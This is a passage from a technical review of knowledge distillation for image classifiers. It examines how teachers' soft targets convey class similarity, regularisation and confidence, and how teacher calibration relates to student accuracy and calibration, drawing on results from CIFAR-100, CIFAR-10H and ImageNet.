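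These methods treat the least probable classes differently from Tang and colleagues, who flattened them as noise. Zheng and Cheng gave the differences among these classes more weight and found that students improved. *Local Dense Logit Relations for Enhanced Knowledge Distillation* (2025) left the teacher's most confident classes out of the incorrect-class part. Without the top seven, one student on CIFAR-100 improved from 74.15% to 74.28% and another from 75.42% to 75.78%, but without only the top three, both did slightly worse than with Zhao and colleagues' version. These results suggest that a student can learn a good deal from the order of classes that its teacher has almost ruled out, although the differences are too small and irregular to show that the unlikely classes are more useful than the likely ones.

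## Zhou and colleagues, 2021: teacher outputs compared with the meaning of class names

A soft target shows which classes a teacher treats as similar, but not why. A teacher may give a picture of a maple some probability of being an oak because both are trees, because the two look alike in photographs, or because that particular network confuses them. A confusion peculiar to one network would probably not help a student much. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, compared the similarity in teachers' outputs with the meanings of ImageNet's class names. Most of their paper is instead about how strongly a student should follow its teacher on each image.

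### Two measures of similarity in meaning

Zhou and colleagues took the meanings from WordNet, an English dictionary database that places each concept below a more general one, as it places oak below tree. They used two measures of how close two concepts are in this hierarchy, Leacock-Chodorow (LCH) and Wu-Palmer (WUP):

LCH(a, b) = −log[L / (2D)]

WUP(a, b) = 2 × depth(c) / [depth(a) + depth(b)]

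L is the number of concepts on the shortest path from a to b, counting both ends, and D is the depth of the whole hierarchy. The concept c is the most specific one above both a and b.

In a small example hierarchy, "thing" is at depth 1, "living thing" and "artefact" are at depth 2, and "tree", "dog" and "vehicle" are at depth 3. At depth 4, "maple" and "oak" are under "tree", "poodle" is under "dog" and "lorry" is under "vehicle".

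| Pair | Common concept | Path length L | LCH | WUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and oak | Tree | 3 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Maple and poodle | Living thing | 5 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Maple and lorry | Thing | 7 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Tree and dog | Living thing | 3 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Both measures put maple closest to oak and furthest from lorry. They differ on tree and dog, which are the same number of steps apart as maple and oak. LCH counts only the steps, so it scores the two pairs equally. WUP scores tree and dog lower because their shared category, "living thing", is more general than "tree", the category maple and oak share.

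### Meaning or appearance

For every ImageNet class, Zhou and colleagues calculated how the teacher term changes the gradient of each of the student's logits, compared with training on hard labels. At T = 1, the change for an incorrect class is −q, where q is the teacher's probability for that class. They used T = 4 and averaged over the training images of each class to get a 1,000 by 1,000 table, then smoothed it and plotted it beside similar plots of LCH and WUP.

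The plots looked alike for two teacher-student pairs, one of VGG networks (an older convolutional design) and one of ResNets, and both resembled the WordNet plots. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the similarity in soft targets agrees with the meaning of the class names. They gave no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the agreement is unknown. Smoothing also hides differences between neighbouring classes, so the plots mainly show large groups.

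Large groups of classes alone could produce much of the resemblance. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) calculated WUP for all pairs of ImageNet classes and found a conspicuous block of high values for the dog breeds, which convolutional networks also treat as similar. On CIFAR-100, the WordNet similarities in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) fall into two main blocks, animals and artificial objects. A teacher could reproduce such blocks without capturing finer distinctions, such as whether a maple is more like an oak or a willow. The correlations that Tang and colleagues found within CIFAR-100's super-classes are evidence at a finer level, since each super-class has only five members.

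An image classifier is not given the meaning of class names, so it can learn about meaning only through appearance. Related things tend to look alike, so similarity in meaning often matches similarity in appearance, but where they differ, the network's similarity is visual. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) compared the nearest classes according to a network's outputs with the nearest ones in WordNet. For Egyptian cat, the two lists were similar. For soccer ball, the network's list included football helmet, which is far away in WordNet, and for mushroom and for red wine, the two lists had little in common.

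The similarity also appears across networks. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, averaged the outputs of a 152-layer ResNet over the CIFAR-100 test images of each class and compared these averages, leaving out the correct class, with the mistakes of an 18-layer ResNet trained on hard labels. The correlation was about 0.85, so the wrong classes to which the large network gave some probability were largely those that the small network chose by mistake.

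A stricter measure, the overlap between the two sets of values divided by their union, was only 0.38. That measure also falls when the totals differ. If the teacher assigns a total probability of 0.12 to the incorrect classes and the small network is wrong on 0.24 of the images, the overlap cannot exceed 0.5, even if both totals are spread across the classes in the same proportions. With 100 test images per class, the small network makes only about 25 mistakes per class, too few to estimate the pattern precisely. The result suggests that much of the similarity comes from the images, although the networks' shared ResNet design and training set could also explain some of it.

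### Bias and variance in a classifier's probabilities

In the main part of their paper, Zhou and colleagues described distillation as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Networks of the same kind, trained on different training sets, will give somewhat different probabilities for the same maple picture. Variance measures how far the individual outputs lie from their average, and bias measures how far that average lies from the hard label. If the loss is cross-entropy and the average is a geometric mean rescaled to sum to 1, the expected loss is exactly the sum of bias and variance.

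Suppose there are two classes, maple and oak, and two equally likely training sets:

| Targets | Probability of maple | Average | Bias | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.90 or 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Soft targets | 0.75 or 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

In this invented case, soft targets keep the network further from full confidence, which increases the bias, but they also make its output depend less on the training set. The variance falls by more than the bias rises, so the expected loss is lower.

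Zhou and colleagues assumed that distillation lowers variance and did not measure variance across different training sets. They cited Müller and colleagues' finding that networks trained on soft targets are better calibrated, but Müller and colleagues measured calibration in networks trained with label smoothing, not in distilled students. A well-calibrated network can also have high variance, so the finding is indirect support at best.

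### Regularisation samples

Zhou and colleagues then looked at individual images. They split the teacher term into the ordinary hard-label loss, which they treated as reducing bias, and a remainder, which they treated as reducing variance. They called an image a regularisation sample if the remainder's gradient is larger in magnitude. Let p be the student's confidence in the correct class and q the teacher's. At T = 1, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1 for the hard-label loss and 1 − q for the remainder. The remainder's is larger when p is greater than q, so the regularisation samples are the images on which the teacher term lowers the student's confidence.

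They counted these samples among CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, with a Wide-ResNet 40-2 as the teacher and a Wide-ResNet 16-2 as the student. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Temperature | Teacher's training | Student's accuracy (%) | Regularisation samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hard labels | 74.79 | 15,379 |
| 2 | Label smoothing | 74.62 | 25,235 |
| 4 | Hard labels | 74.92 | 17,709 |
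| 4 | Label smoothing | 74.59 | 24,775 |
| 6 | Hard labels | 75.10 | 17,408 |
| 6 | Label smoothing | 74.46 | 24,538 |

At each temperature, the smoothed teacher produced more regularisation samples and a slightly worse student. Zhou and colleagues inferred that too many of these samples harm distillation. The evidence is weak, because smoothing also removes class similarity from the teacher's outputs, which could itself lower the student's accuracy. Among the hard-label teachers, the fewest regularisation samples and the lowest accuracy both occurred at T = 2.

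Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly by applying the teacher term to only some of the images, at T = 4. The student reached 73.26% accuracy with hard labels alone and 74.92% with ordinary distillation. Applying the teacher term only to the regularisation samples gave 73.86%, about a third of the full gain, while applying it only to the other images gave 74.59%, or 80% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from images on which the teacher was still raising the student's confidence. The regularisation samples also helped, but the experiment does not show whether this was because the teacher term restrained confidence or because it passed on class similarity, since it does both.

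Another experiment seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues tried to transfer only class similarity by deleting the correct class from the sum in the teacher term, and the student reached just 73.51%. With the same pair of networks, Zhao and colleagues' incorrect-class part had reached 74.76%. The difference probably comes from the formulas. After the deletion, the remaining terms of the cross-entropy still push the correct class's logit down on every image, because the student can match the other probabilities better by lowering its confidence in the correct class. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the incorrect classes' probabilities to sum to 1.

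### Weighting soft targets image by image

Since leaving out the regularisation samples lowered accuracy, Zhou and colleagues kept them and reduced their influence. They multiplied the teacher term for each image by

weight = 1 − exp(−log p / log q)

with both confidences taken at T = 1. If the teacher's confidence is 0.90, an image on which the student's confidence is 0.60 gets a weight of 0.99. The weight falls to 0.63 when the student reaches 0.90, and to 0.25 at 0.97. The full hard-label loss is then added to this weighted term.

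These are accuracies in per cent, with the figures for ordinary distillation taken from earlier papers:

| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Hard labels | Ordinary distillation | Weighted distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet 40-2 | Wide-ResNet 40-1 | 71.98 | 73.54 | 74.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 56 layers | ResNet, 20 layers | 69.06 | 70.66 | 72.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet 32×4 | ResNet 8×4 | 72.50 | 73.33 | 76.05 |
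| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet 40-2 | ShuffleNetV1 | 70.50 | 74.83 | 76.21 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 34 layers | ResNet, 18 layers | 69.75 | 70.67 | 72.04 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 50 layers | MobileNet | 68.87 | 70.49 | 71.52 |

Across all eight pairs on CIFAR-100, weighting improved on ordinary distillation by 0.9 to 2.7 points. Part of this gain may come from tuning, because Zhou and colleagues searched for the best strength of their weighted term. When they ran both methods themselves, with the Wide-ResNet 16-2 as the student, the gain was 0.9 points at T = 4. Weighting also halved the disadvantage of the smoothed teacher at T = 6, from 0.64 to 0.32 points.

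The method relaxes the limit on confidence where distillation would impose it, and accuracy rises. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a student benefits mainly from having its confidence limited on images it already classifies confidently. Zhou and colleagues did not report calibration, so the student may also have become more overconfident. The gain does not come only from the regularisation samples, because weighting still raised accuracy from 74.59% to 75.35% when they used the teacher term on the other images alone.

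### True class probabilities as targets

Zhou and colleagues measured bias relative to the hard label, so in their account softening a target always adds bias. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) treats the hard label as a single random draw from the image's true class probabilities, as Zhang and Sabuncu had. For example, if 70% of pictures that look exactly like a blurred picture of a tree show maples and 30% show oaks, the true probabilities for that picture are 0.7 for maple and 0.3 for oak.

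Suppose a student gives this picture 0.8 for maple and 0.2 for oak. Its loss is 0.22 if the label is maple and 1.61 if it is oak. If five sampled labels include four maples and one oak, the average loss is 0.50. If they include two maples and three oaks, it is 1.05. With the true probabilities as the target, the loss is always 0.7 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.64, which is the value the average sampled loss approaches as the number of labels grows.

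Menon and colleagues proved that this holds generally. For any fixed student, the training loss has the same expected value with true probabilities as with hard labels, but its variance is never higher with the probabilities. The variances are equal only if, for every image, the label is certain or the student's loss is the same for every possible label. A loss that varies less between training sets is a better guide to performance on new images. In an artificial two-class problem with known probabilities, students trained on the probabilities were clearly more accurate than those trained on hard labels when there were few examples, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew.

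A real teacher only estimates the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues bounded the expected squared gap between the student's training loss and its true average loss by a sum of two terms:

V / N + constant × (average distance between q and q*)²

Here V is the variance of the distilled loss on a single image, N is the number of images, q is the teacher's output and q* the true probabilities. The first term shrinks with more images, but the second depends only on the teacher. A teacher therefore helps to the extent that its probabilities are close to the true ones, and even an accurate teacher can have probabilities that are far from them.

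The proof assumes that teacher and student learn from separate images, although most distillation experiments use the same ones. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) used cross-fitting to extend this approach to shared training data, so that each image's target comes from a teacher that did not train on that image. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objected that lower variance in the loss does not by itself explain higher accuracy. Menon and colleagues did bound the loss, not the error rate, and acknowledged that their bounds may be loose. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) analysed the student's training steps and found that teachers closer to the true probabilities made training less noisy and final accuracy higher.

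Menon and colleagues' best evidence for their criterion comes from a set of artificial teachers. In a problem with two classes, they made the true probabilities more or less extreme without changing which class was more likely. All these teachers were equally accurate, but the student trained with the undistorted one was the most accurate. With only two classes, the differences between students must come from target confidence. Confidence that was too low or too high harmed the student. This supports the argument by Tang and colleagues and by Zhang and Sabuncu that each example needs a suitable target confidence, not simply a lower one.

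On CIFAR-100 the true probabilities are unknown, so Menon and colleagues judged teachers by their loss on test images. They trained ResNet teachers with 8 to 56 layers and used each to teach an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but the 14-layer teacher had the lowest loss and produced the best student. The gap in size between teacher and student could also explain this, although the general trend was the same for students with 14 and 20 layers. In another experiment, a 32-layer teacher's probabilities had the smallest squared error at T = 2, while the student did best at T = 3, so the criterion is only a rough guide. (Kim and colleagues examined in 2025 whether a teacher's calibration predicts its student's accuracy.)

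### Human judgements of CIFAR-10 images

Human judgements are another way to estimate the true probabilities. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked 2,571 people to sort CIFAR-10's test images into the ten classes. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgements, about 51 for each of the 10,000 images. If 36 of 51 people choose cat and 15 choose dog, the soft target is 0.71 for cat and 0.29 for dog.

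People mostly agreed with one another. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used these judgements to give each image an uncertainty score, and more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. If human disagreement is a fair measure of ambiguity, the true class probabilities of most CIFAR-10 images are close to hard labels. Menon and colleagues' argument would then probably explain only a small part of the benefit of distillation on such images. A teacher may still help there because a small network cannot tell apart some images that people find clear.

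Peterson and colleagues compared the outputs of eight convolutional networks with the human judgements. They trained each network on the usual hard labels, then trained it further on 9,000 of the test images with one of several kinds of target. The table gives the average cross-entropy over the eight networks, where lower is better. The middle column shows cross-entropy against human judgements of held-out images, and the right-hand column shows it against hard labels on a version of CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newer images from the same classes.

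| Targets in further training | Human judgements | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Hard labels | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Average human judgements for each class | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Human judgements for each image | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Hard labels drawn from the human judgements | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Networks trained on hard labels matched people poorly, and more accurate networks did not consistently match them better. Averaging the outputs of all eight original networks lowered the cross-entropy to 0.41, still well above the 0.31 of networks trained on human judgements. An ordinary teacher's soft targets are therefore an imperfect substitute for human ones. Cross-entropy does not show how much of the difference comes from overconfidence and how much from differences in class similarity. Peterson and colleagues found some difference in similarity, since training on human judgements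 also improved the networks' second choices by about 5% on average.

When targets are averaged over each class, every cat picture gets the same target. These targets matched people less well than separate targets for each image, but did equally well on the new images in CIFAR-10.1. General class similarity and a suitable confidence for each class were apparently enough there. In Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, however, fixed similarities for each class fell well short of a real teacher. The results are not directly comparable, because Tang and colleagues measured accuracy and CIFAR-10 has far fewer similar classes.

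In the last row, Peterson and colleagues trained the network on hard labels, but drew a new label for each image from the human judgements in every epoch. This worked at least as well as training on the full soft target. Over 150 epochs the draws average out, so the student gets nearly the same information either way. The harm to a student seems to come from repeating one random label, not from using hard labels.

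Human targets also helped when Peterson and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the same small set of images. Average accuracy on the 50,000 ordinary training images, which these networks had not seen, rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. It rose from 49.4% to 51.4% on rescaled ImageNet pictures of objects that matched the classes less closely, such as zebras for the horse class. The networks became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. A uniform reduction in confidence, as in label smoothing, would not be expected to produce this difference.

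### Features that students share with their teachers

Kang and Kim examined the networks' internals to see what a teacher's outputs change. They trained 20 ResNets with 18 layers on CIFAR-100's hard labels, another 20 as students, and 20 teachers with 152 layers. They trained the students at T = 2, with a weight of 0.85 on the teacher's outputs and 0.15 on the hard labels.

For each network, Zhou and colleagues reduced the outputs of the layer before the logits to the 50 directions in which these outputs varied most. They grouped directions that responded to the same images in different networks and treated each group as one feature. They then recorded which features were strongly active in each network for each image.

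Networks trained on hard labels used about 71 features per image, students about 60 and teachers about 59. The hard-label networks had many features that were active on only a few images, whereas students and teachers had fewer of these and reused the others more often. Students shared 170 features with their teachers and 132 with the hard-label networks, even though the hard-label networks had the same architecture as the students. Kang and Kim concluded that distillation acts as a regulariser by suppressing features that are specific to a few images.

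The student therefore seems to acquire some of the teacher's internal organisation as well as lower confidence. But Kang and Kim did not include networks trained with label smoothing or shuffled outputs, so their experiment does not show whether class similarity or target confidence caused the change. Fewer rare features are a sign of regularisation, but they do not prove that the missing features were useless.

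They also tested whether class similarity has the same kind of effect without a teacher. In what they call confusion distillation, the soft target for every image of a class comes from the network's own mistakes on that class. Periods of training with these targets alternate with periods of training on hard labels only. If the network classifies 80% of maples correctly and mistakes 10% for oaks, the target for every maple is about 0.80 for maple and 0.10 for oak. These targets also limit confidence, so the test does not isolate the effect of class similarity.

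When both methods ran for 200 epochs, confusion distillation raised the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet from 75.86% to 76.85%. The gains for ResNets with 34 and 50 layers were only 0.26 and 0.15 points, within the variation between runs, and a DenseNet lost 0.32 points. After 300 epochs of confusion distillation, all four networks beat their baselines, but the baselines had trained for only 200. Using the confusion targets for too long lowered accuracy. Kang and Kim attributed this to misleading confusions, such as bird with car, which training then reinforced. So a network's own mistakes are a weaker source of class similarity than their correlation of 0.85 with a teacher's outputs might suggest.

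## Kim and colleagues, 2025: calibrated teachers and calibrated students

Menon and colleagues argued that a teacher is good when its probabilities are close to the true ones. If so, a well-calibrated teacher should produce a more accurate student than an overconfident one. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this on CIFAR-100 in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* and found that a teacher's calibration error predicted its student's accuracy better than the teacher's own accuracy did.

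A student can become more accurate and still be overconfident. In ordinary distillation, it tends to copy its teacher's confidence.

### Adaptive calibration error

The ECE looks only at the class a network ranks first. Kim and colleagues wanted a measure that also covers the other classes, so they used the adaptive calibration error (ACE):

ACE = 1 / (C × R) × Σ_k Σ_r |accuracy_r,k − confidence_r,k|

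For each class k of the C classes, one sorts the test images by the probability the network gives to k and splits them into R groups of equal size. One then compares the average probability in each group with the share of its images that belong to k.

The CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 images, 100 of which are maples. If they are ranked by maple probability and split into ten groups of 1,000, the top group might have an average probability of 0.12 and contain 90 maples. Its gap would be 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03. If the second group has an average probability of 0.002 and contains eight maples, its gap is 0.006. With almost no error in the other eight groups, the average gap for maple is about 0.0036. ACE values are small because most images get almost no probability for most classes.

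A network can have a low ECE and still divide the remaining probability badly among the other classes, for example by often giving oak 0.12 on pictures that are never oaks. ACE counts this as an error, which makes it a sensible way to judge a teacher. But ACE therefore measures confidence and class similarity together, so a correlation between ACE and student accuracy cannot show which of the two matters.

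### Seventeen teachers

Kim and colleagues used 17 trained networks as teachers for two students, a Wide-ResNet 16-2 and a ShuffleNetV2. They reported how much of the variation in student accuracy was accounted for by the teacher's ACE and by its accuracy, measured as R². The R² for ACE was 0.92 with the Wide-ResNet and 0.90 with the ShuffleNetV2, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for accuracy.

They explained this by treating an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of calibrated probabilities and the hard label:

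teacher's output = (1 − k) × calibrated probabilities + k × hard label

Here k is the degree of overconfidence, from 0 to 1. If the teacher term has a weight of α, the student's combined target gives the hard label a weight of 1 − α + αk and the calibrated probabilities a weight of α(1 − k). With α = 0.9 and k = 0.5, the hard label has a weight of 0.55 and the calibrated probabilities 0.45, even though the teacher term was meant to dominate.

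The calculation holds only at T = 1, but the CIFAR-100 experiments used T = 4. It also fits both explanations of distillation equally well, because a hard label neither limits confidence nor contains class similarity.

The 17 teachers differed in accuracy as well as calibration, which complicates the comparison. A teacher that is almost certain of every prediction has a calibration error close to its error rate, so for very confident teachers, calibration error and accuracy partly measure the same thing.

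The teachers also differ in size. Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, suggested that larger teachers can be too overconfident for a student to imitate well. After they calibrated the teachers, the larger ones produced better students. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit the Essence of Distilling Knowledge through Calibration*, also proposed calibration as the common cause of "capacity mismatch", the finding that a better teacher can produce a worse student. In both accounts, a teacher's size harms the student only by making the teacher overconfident. A comparison of 17 trained networks cannot confirm this, because size, architecture and calibration all vary at once.

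The teacher's architecture matters too. In a later comparison of nine teachers by Kim and colleagues, the three VGG networks produced the three weakest students and were also the three least accurate teachers.

### Softening the teacher

Kim and colleagues give better evidence with an experiment that changes only the teacher's calibration. They divided the teacher's logits by 1.5, then distilled as usual at T = 4, with a weight of 0.9 on the teacher term. The table gives student accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the plain distillation figures that *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* reports for the same pairs of networks.

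| Teacher | Student | Plain distillation | Softened teacher | Plain distillation, other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 56 layers | ResNet, 20 layers | 70.90 | 71.38 | 70.66 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | ResNet, 32 layers | 73.62 | 74.00 | 73.08 |
| ResNet 32×4 | ResNet 8×4 | 75.69 | 76.00 | 73.33 |
| Wide-ResNet 40-2 | Wide-ResNet 16-2 | 75.33 | 75.80 | 74.92 |
| Wide-ResNet 40-2 | Wide-ResNet 40-1 | 73.43 | 74.42 | 73.54 |
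| VGG, 13 layers | VGG, 8 layers | 73.96 | 74.09 | 72.98 |
| ResNet 32×4 | ShuffleNetV1 | 72.69 | 73.73 | 74.07 |
| Wide-ResNet 40-2 | ShuffleNetV1 | 73.13 | 73.53 | 74.83 |
| VGG, 13 layers | MobileNetV2 | 65.07 | 67.24 | 67.37 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | MobileNetV2 | 64.78 | 66.71 | 67.35 |
| ResNet 32×4 | ShuffleNetV2 | 76.15 | 75.99 | 74.45 |

When teacher and student came from the same family, softening added between 0.13 and 0.99 points. The standard deviations were between 0.12 and 0.37, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, but all six differences were positive. Softening also added 0.21 to 0.45 points for these pairs when Kim and colleagues combined it with a stronger distillation method.

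The larger gains for pairs from different families, up to 2.17 points, are less convincing. In the four pairs where softening helped, the student with the softened teacher was still less accurate than the plainly distilled student in the last column. Plain distillation worked unusually badly in these runs, and softening may mostly have made up for that. The same applies to one ImageNet result. A MobileNet taught by a 50-layer ResNet improved from 68.58% with plain distillation to 71.55% with softening. But the 68.58% was lower than its accuracy with hard labels, and other studies report about 70.5% for plain distillation.

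One of Kim and colleagues' measurements also weakens the link between calibration and accuracy. Dividing the logits of the ResNet 32×4 by 1.5 cut its ECE from 9.3% to 2.9% but raised its ACE from 0.081 to 0.131. ACE had predicted student accuracy across 17 teachers, and by that measure this teacher was now worse calibrated, yet its ShuffleNetV1 student still gained a point in accuracy. Students also did well when Kim and colleagues softened teachers enough to make them somewhat underconfident. They suggested that such a teacher balances the hard label, whose confidence is 100%. The benefit may therefore come from softer targets in general rather than from calibration, and changing the temperature does not separate the two explanations.

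Kim and colleagues tried two other ways of calibrating the nine teachers. Vector scaling, which rescales each class's logit separately, raised student accuracy by 0.4 points on average, compared with 0.5 for a single temperature. Training the teacher with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, raised student accuracy by almost one point. Mixup also made the teachers 0.4 to 2.5 points more accurate, and Kim and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the cause of the students' improvement hard to identify. Teacher accuracy is probably not the whole cause. The students of the two teachers that gained least from mixup (0.44 and 0.50 points) improved by 1.3 points, while the student of the teacher that gained most (2.5 points) improved by only 0.5.

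### A shared temperature copies the teacher's confidence

These accuracies do not show whether the students were calibrated. If their teachers were overconfident, the loss used in ordinary distillation is a reason to expect that the students were poorly calibrated too.

A student that perfectly matches its teacher at a shared temperature has the same logits as the teacher, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the softmax. The student is therefore exactly as confident as the teacher when it is used after training at T = 1, whatever the training temperature was.

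Suppose the teacher's logits for an image are 8, 2 and 0:

| Student's training | Student's logits after a perfect match | Student's confidence at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 4 for teacher and student | 8, 2, 0 | 0.997 |
| T = 4 for the teacher, T = 1 for the student | 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.74 |

Both students are trained on the same target, which assigns the first class a probability of 0.74. The first student reaches that value only after dividing its logits by 4. The second has to produce it without this division, so it learns to be less confident. Zhang and Sabuncu had measured this difference in self-distillation.

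The second student is not necessarily better calibrated. If networks are right on 90% of images like this one, the first student is overconfident by about 10 points and the second is underconfident by 16 points. Applying a temperature of about 2.35 to the teacher alone would bring the student's confidence to 0.90. One could also apply temperature scaling to the first student after training.

Kim and colleagues' method lies between the two cases. They divided the teacher's logits by 1.5 and then by 4, and the student's only by 4. A perfect student therefore has logits two thirds as large as the teacher's, and in the example its confidence is 0.98. In effect, it copies a teacher already temperature-scaled with T = 1.5.

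### The entropy term in transformed teacher matching

*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* drops the student's temperature and keeps the teacher's. Its main theoretical result describes exactly how this changes the loss.

Dividing logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With p for the student's probabilities, this means

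log p_k,T = (1/T) log p_k − log Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Multiplying by the teacher's softened probability −q_k,T and summing over the classes turns the left side into the cross-entropy of ordinary distillation and the first term on the right into the cross-entropy without a student temperature. The last term depends only on the student. It is proportional to the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread:

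H_a(p) = 1 / (1 − a) × log Σ_j p_j^a

As a approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy. Setting a = 1/T and rearranging gives

H(q_T, p) = T × H(q_T, p_T) − (T − 1) × H_1/T(p)

The left side is the loss with a temperature for the teacher only. It equals the ordinary teacher term, apart from a constant factor, minus an entropy term. Training minimises the loss, so subtracting entropy encourages the student to spread its probability across the classes. At T = 1 the entropy term disappears and the two methods are the same.

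The students from the example show how the terms trade off at T = 4:

| Student's logits | Ordinary term | Entropy term | Loss without student temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2, 0.5, 0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The student that copies the teacher's logits has the lower ordinary loss term, but the less confident student's entropy reduces its total loss to less than half that of the other. Dropping the student's temperature therefore has much the same purpose as the penalty on confident outputs that Pereyra and colleagues added to the loss by hand.

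The measured outputs fit this account. The paper found that, in 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, ordinary distillation gave higher entropy than hard labels at T = 1, as label smoothing does, but lower entropy at T = 4. The result at T = 4 is the same effect that Sultan had reported in text classification, where students became more confident. In three further pairs, students trained without their own temperature always had much higher entropy than ordinary students.

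The new loss also improved accuracy, beating the listed figures for ordinary distillation by 0.1 to 2.8 points across 13 pairs of networks on CIFAR-100. The teacher and its ranking of the incorrect classes were the same, so the result is good evidence that limiting the student's confidence can raise accuracy beyond the benefit of class similarity. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of confidence, because a student without its own temperature also gets different gradients for the incorrect classes. Higher entropy does not show better calibration, since a student can become underconfident.

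### Measured confidence of students

Two studies measured teachers and their distilled students on the same test images. All the students learned by plain distillation with a shared temperature. Kim and colleagues measured two pairs at T = 4. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (June 2026), Medina, Honeine and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained teachers on CIFAR-100 and distilled each into a small MobileNetV2 at T = 2, without hard labels. The "gap" in the table is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

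| Source | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's gap | Student's accuracy | Student's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Wide-ResNet 40-2 | 75.6 | +11.2 | 75.3 | +11.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet 32×4 | 79.4 | +9.2 | 72.7 | +16.9 |
| Medina and colleagues | ResNet, 152 layers | 82.6 | +6.2 | 82.0 | +6.0 |
| Medina and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.0 | −2.9 | 79.6 | −3.1 |
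| Medina and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 91.5 | +1.2 | 82.8 | +4.7 |
| Medina and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Large | 92.2 | −0.3 | 82.8 | +3.5 |

In three pairs, the student was at most 2.3 points less accurate than its teacher and inherited the teacher's gap between confidence and accuracy nearly unchanged. One of these teachers, ConvNeXt-Tiny, was underconfident, and so was its student.

In the other three pairs, the student was much less accurate than the teacher and clearly more overconfident. This has a simple explanation. If a student copies its teacher's average confidence but is right less often, then

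student's gap = teacher's gap + (teacher's accuracy − student's accuracy)

For the ResNet 32×4 and its ShuffleNetV1 student, this gives 9.2 + 6.7 = 15.9, close to the measured 16.9. For ConvNeXt-Large it gives 9.1, but the measured gap was only 3.5, because the student's average confidence was lower than the teacher's (86.4% against 91.9%). The student was apparently less sure of some images it could not classify well, but not of enough of them to close the gap.

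A perfectly calibrated teacher therefore does not guarantee a calibrated student. The teacher's confidence matches its own accuracy, so a small, less accurate student that copies it will be overconfident. In the doctoral thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) also concludes, from the reliability diagrams of a large teacher and a small student, that distillation transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

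Softening the teacher lowered the student's ECE in both of Kim and colleagues' pairs, from 11.1% to 3.6% for the Wide-ResNet student and from 16.9% to 8.7% for the ShuffleNetV1 student. The ShuffleNetV1 student remained clearly overconfident even though its teacher had become slightly underconfident on average. This is expected, because a temperature chosen to calibrate the teacher is too low for a student that makes many more mistakes.

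Hebbalaguppe, Baranwal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Calibration Transfer via Knowledge Distillation* that label smoothing, rather than calibration in general, explains why teachers trained with it produce poor students. Kim and colleagues' results agree with this, since temperature scaling reduces a teacher's confidence while preserving the order of the incorrect classes.

### Mixup during distillation

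Distillation can also produce a calibrated student from an uncalibrated teacher. Mishra (2023), in *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, combined distillation with mixup and with two methods that cut pieces out of images or paste them into others. This produced calibrated students on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets without a loss of accuracy.

Medina and colleagues examined the combination with mixup more closely. During the student's training, both networks were given blended images, such as 70% of a maple and 30% of a lorry. The teacher had not been trained on such images. On CIFAR-100 at T = 2, mixup raised the accuracy of all four students by 1.5 to 3.5 points. It lowered the ECE of the three overconfident students, from 4.0% to 2.0% with ConvNeXt-Large as the teacher, from 4.8% to 3.2% with the ViT and from 6.1% to 5.0% with the ResNet. The ECE of the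 underconfident student, taught by ConvNeXt-Tiny, rose from 3.1% to 3.6%.

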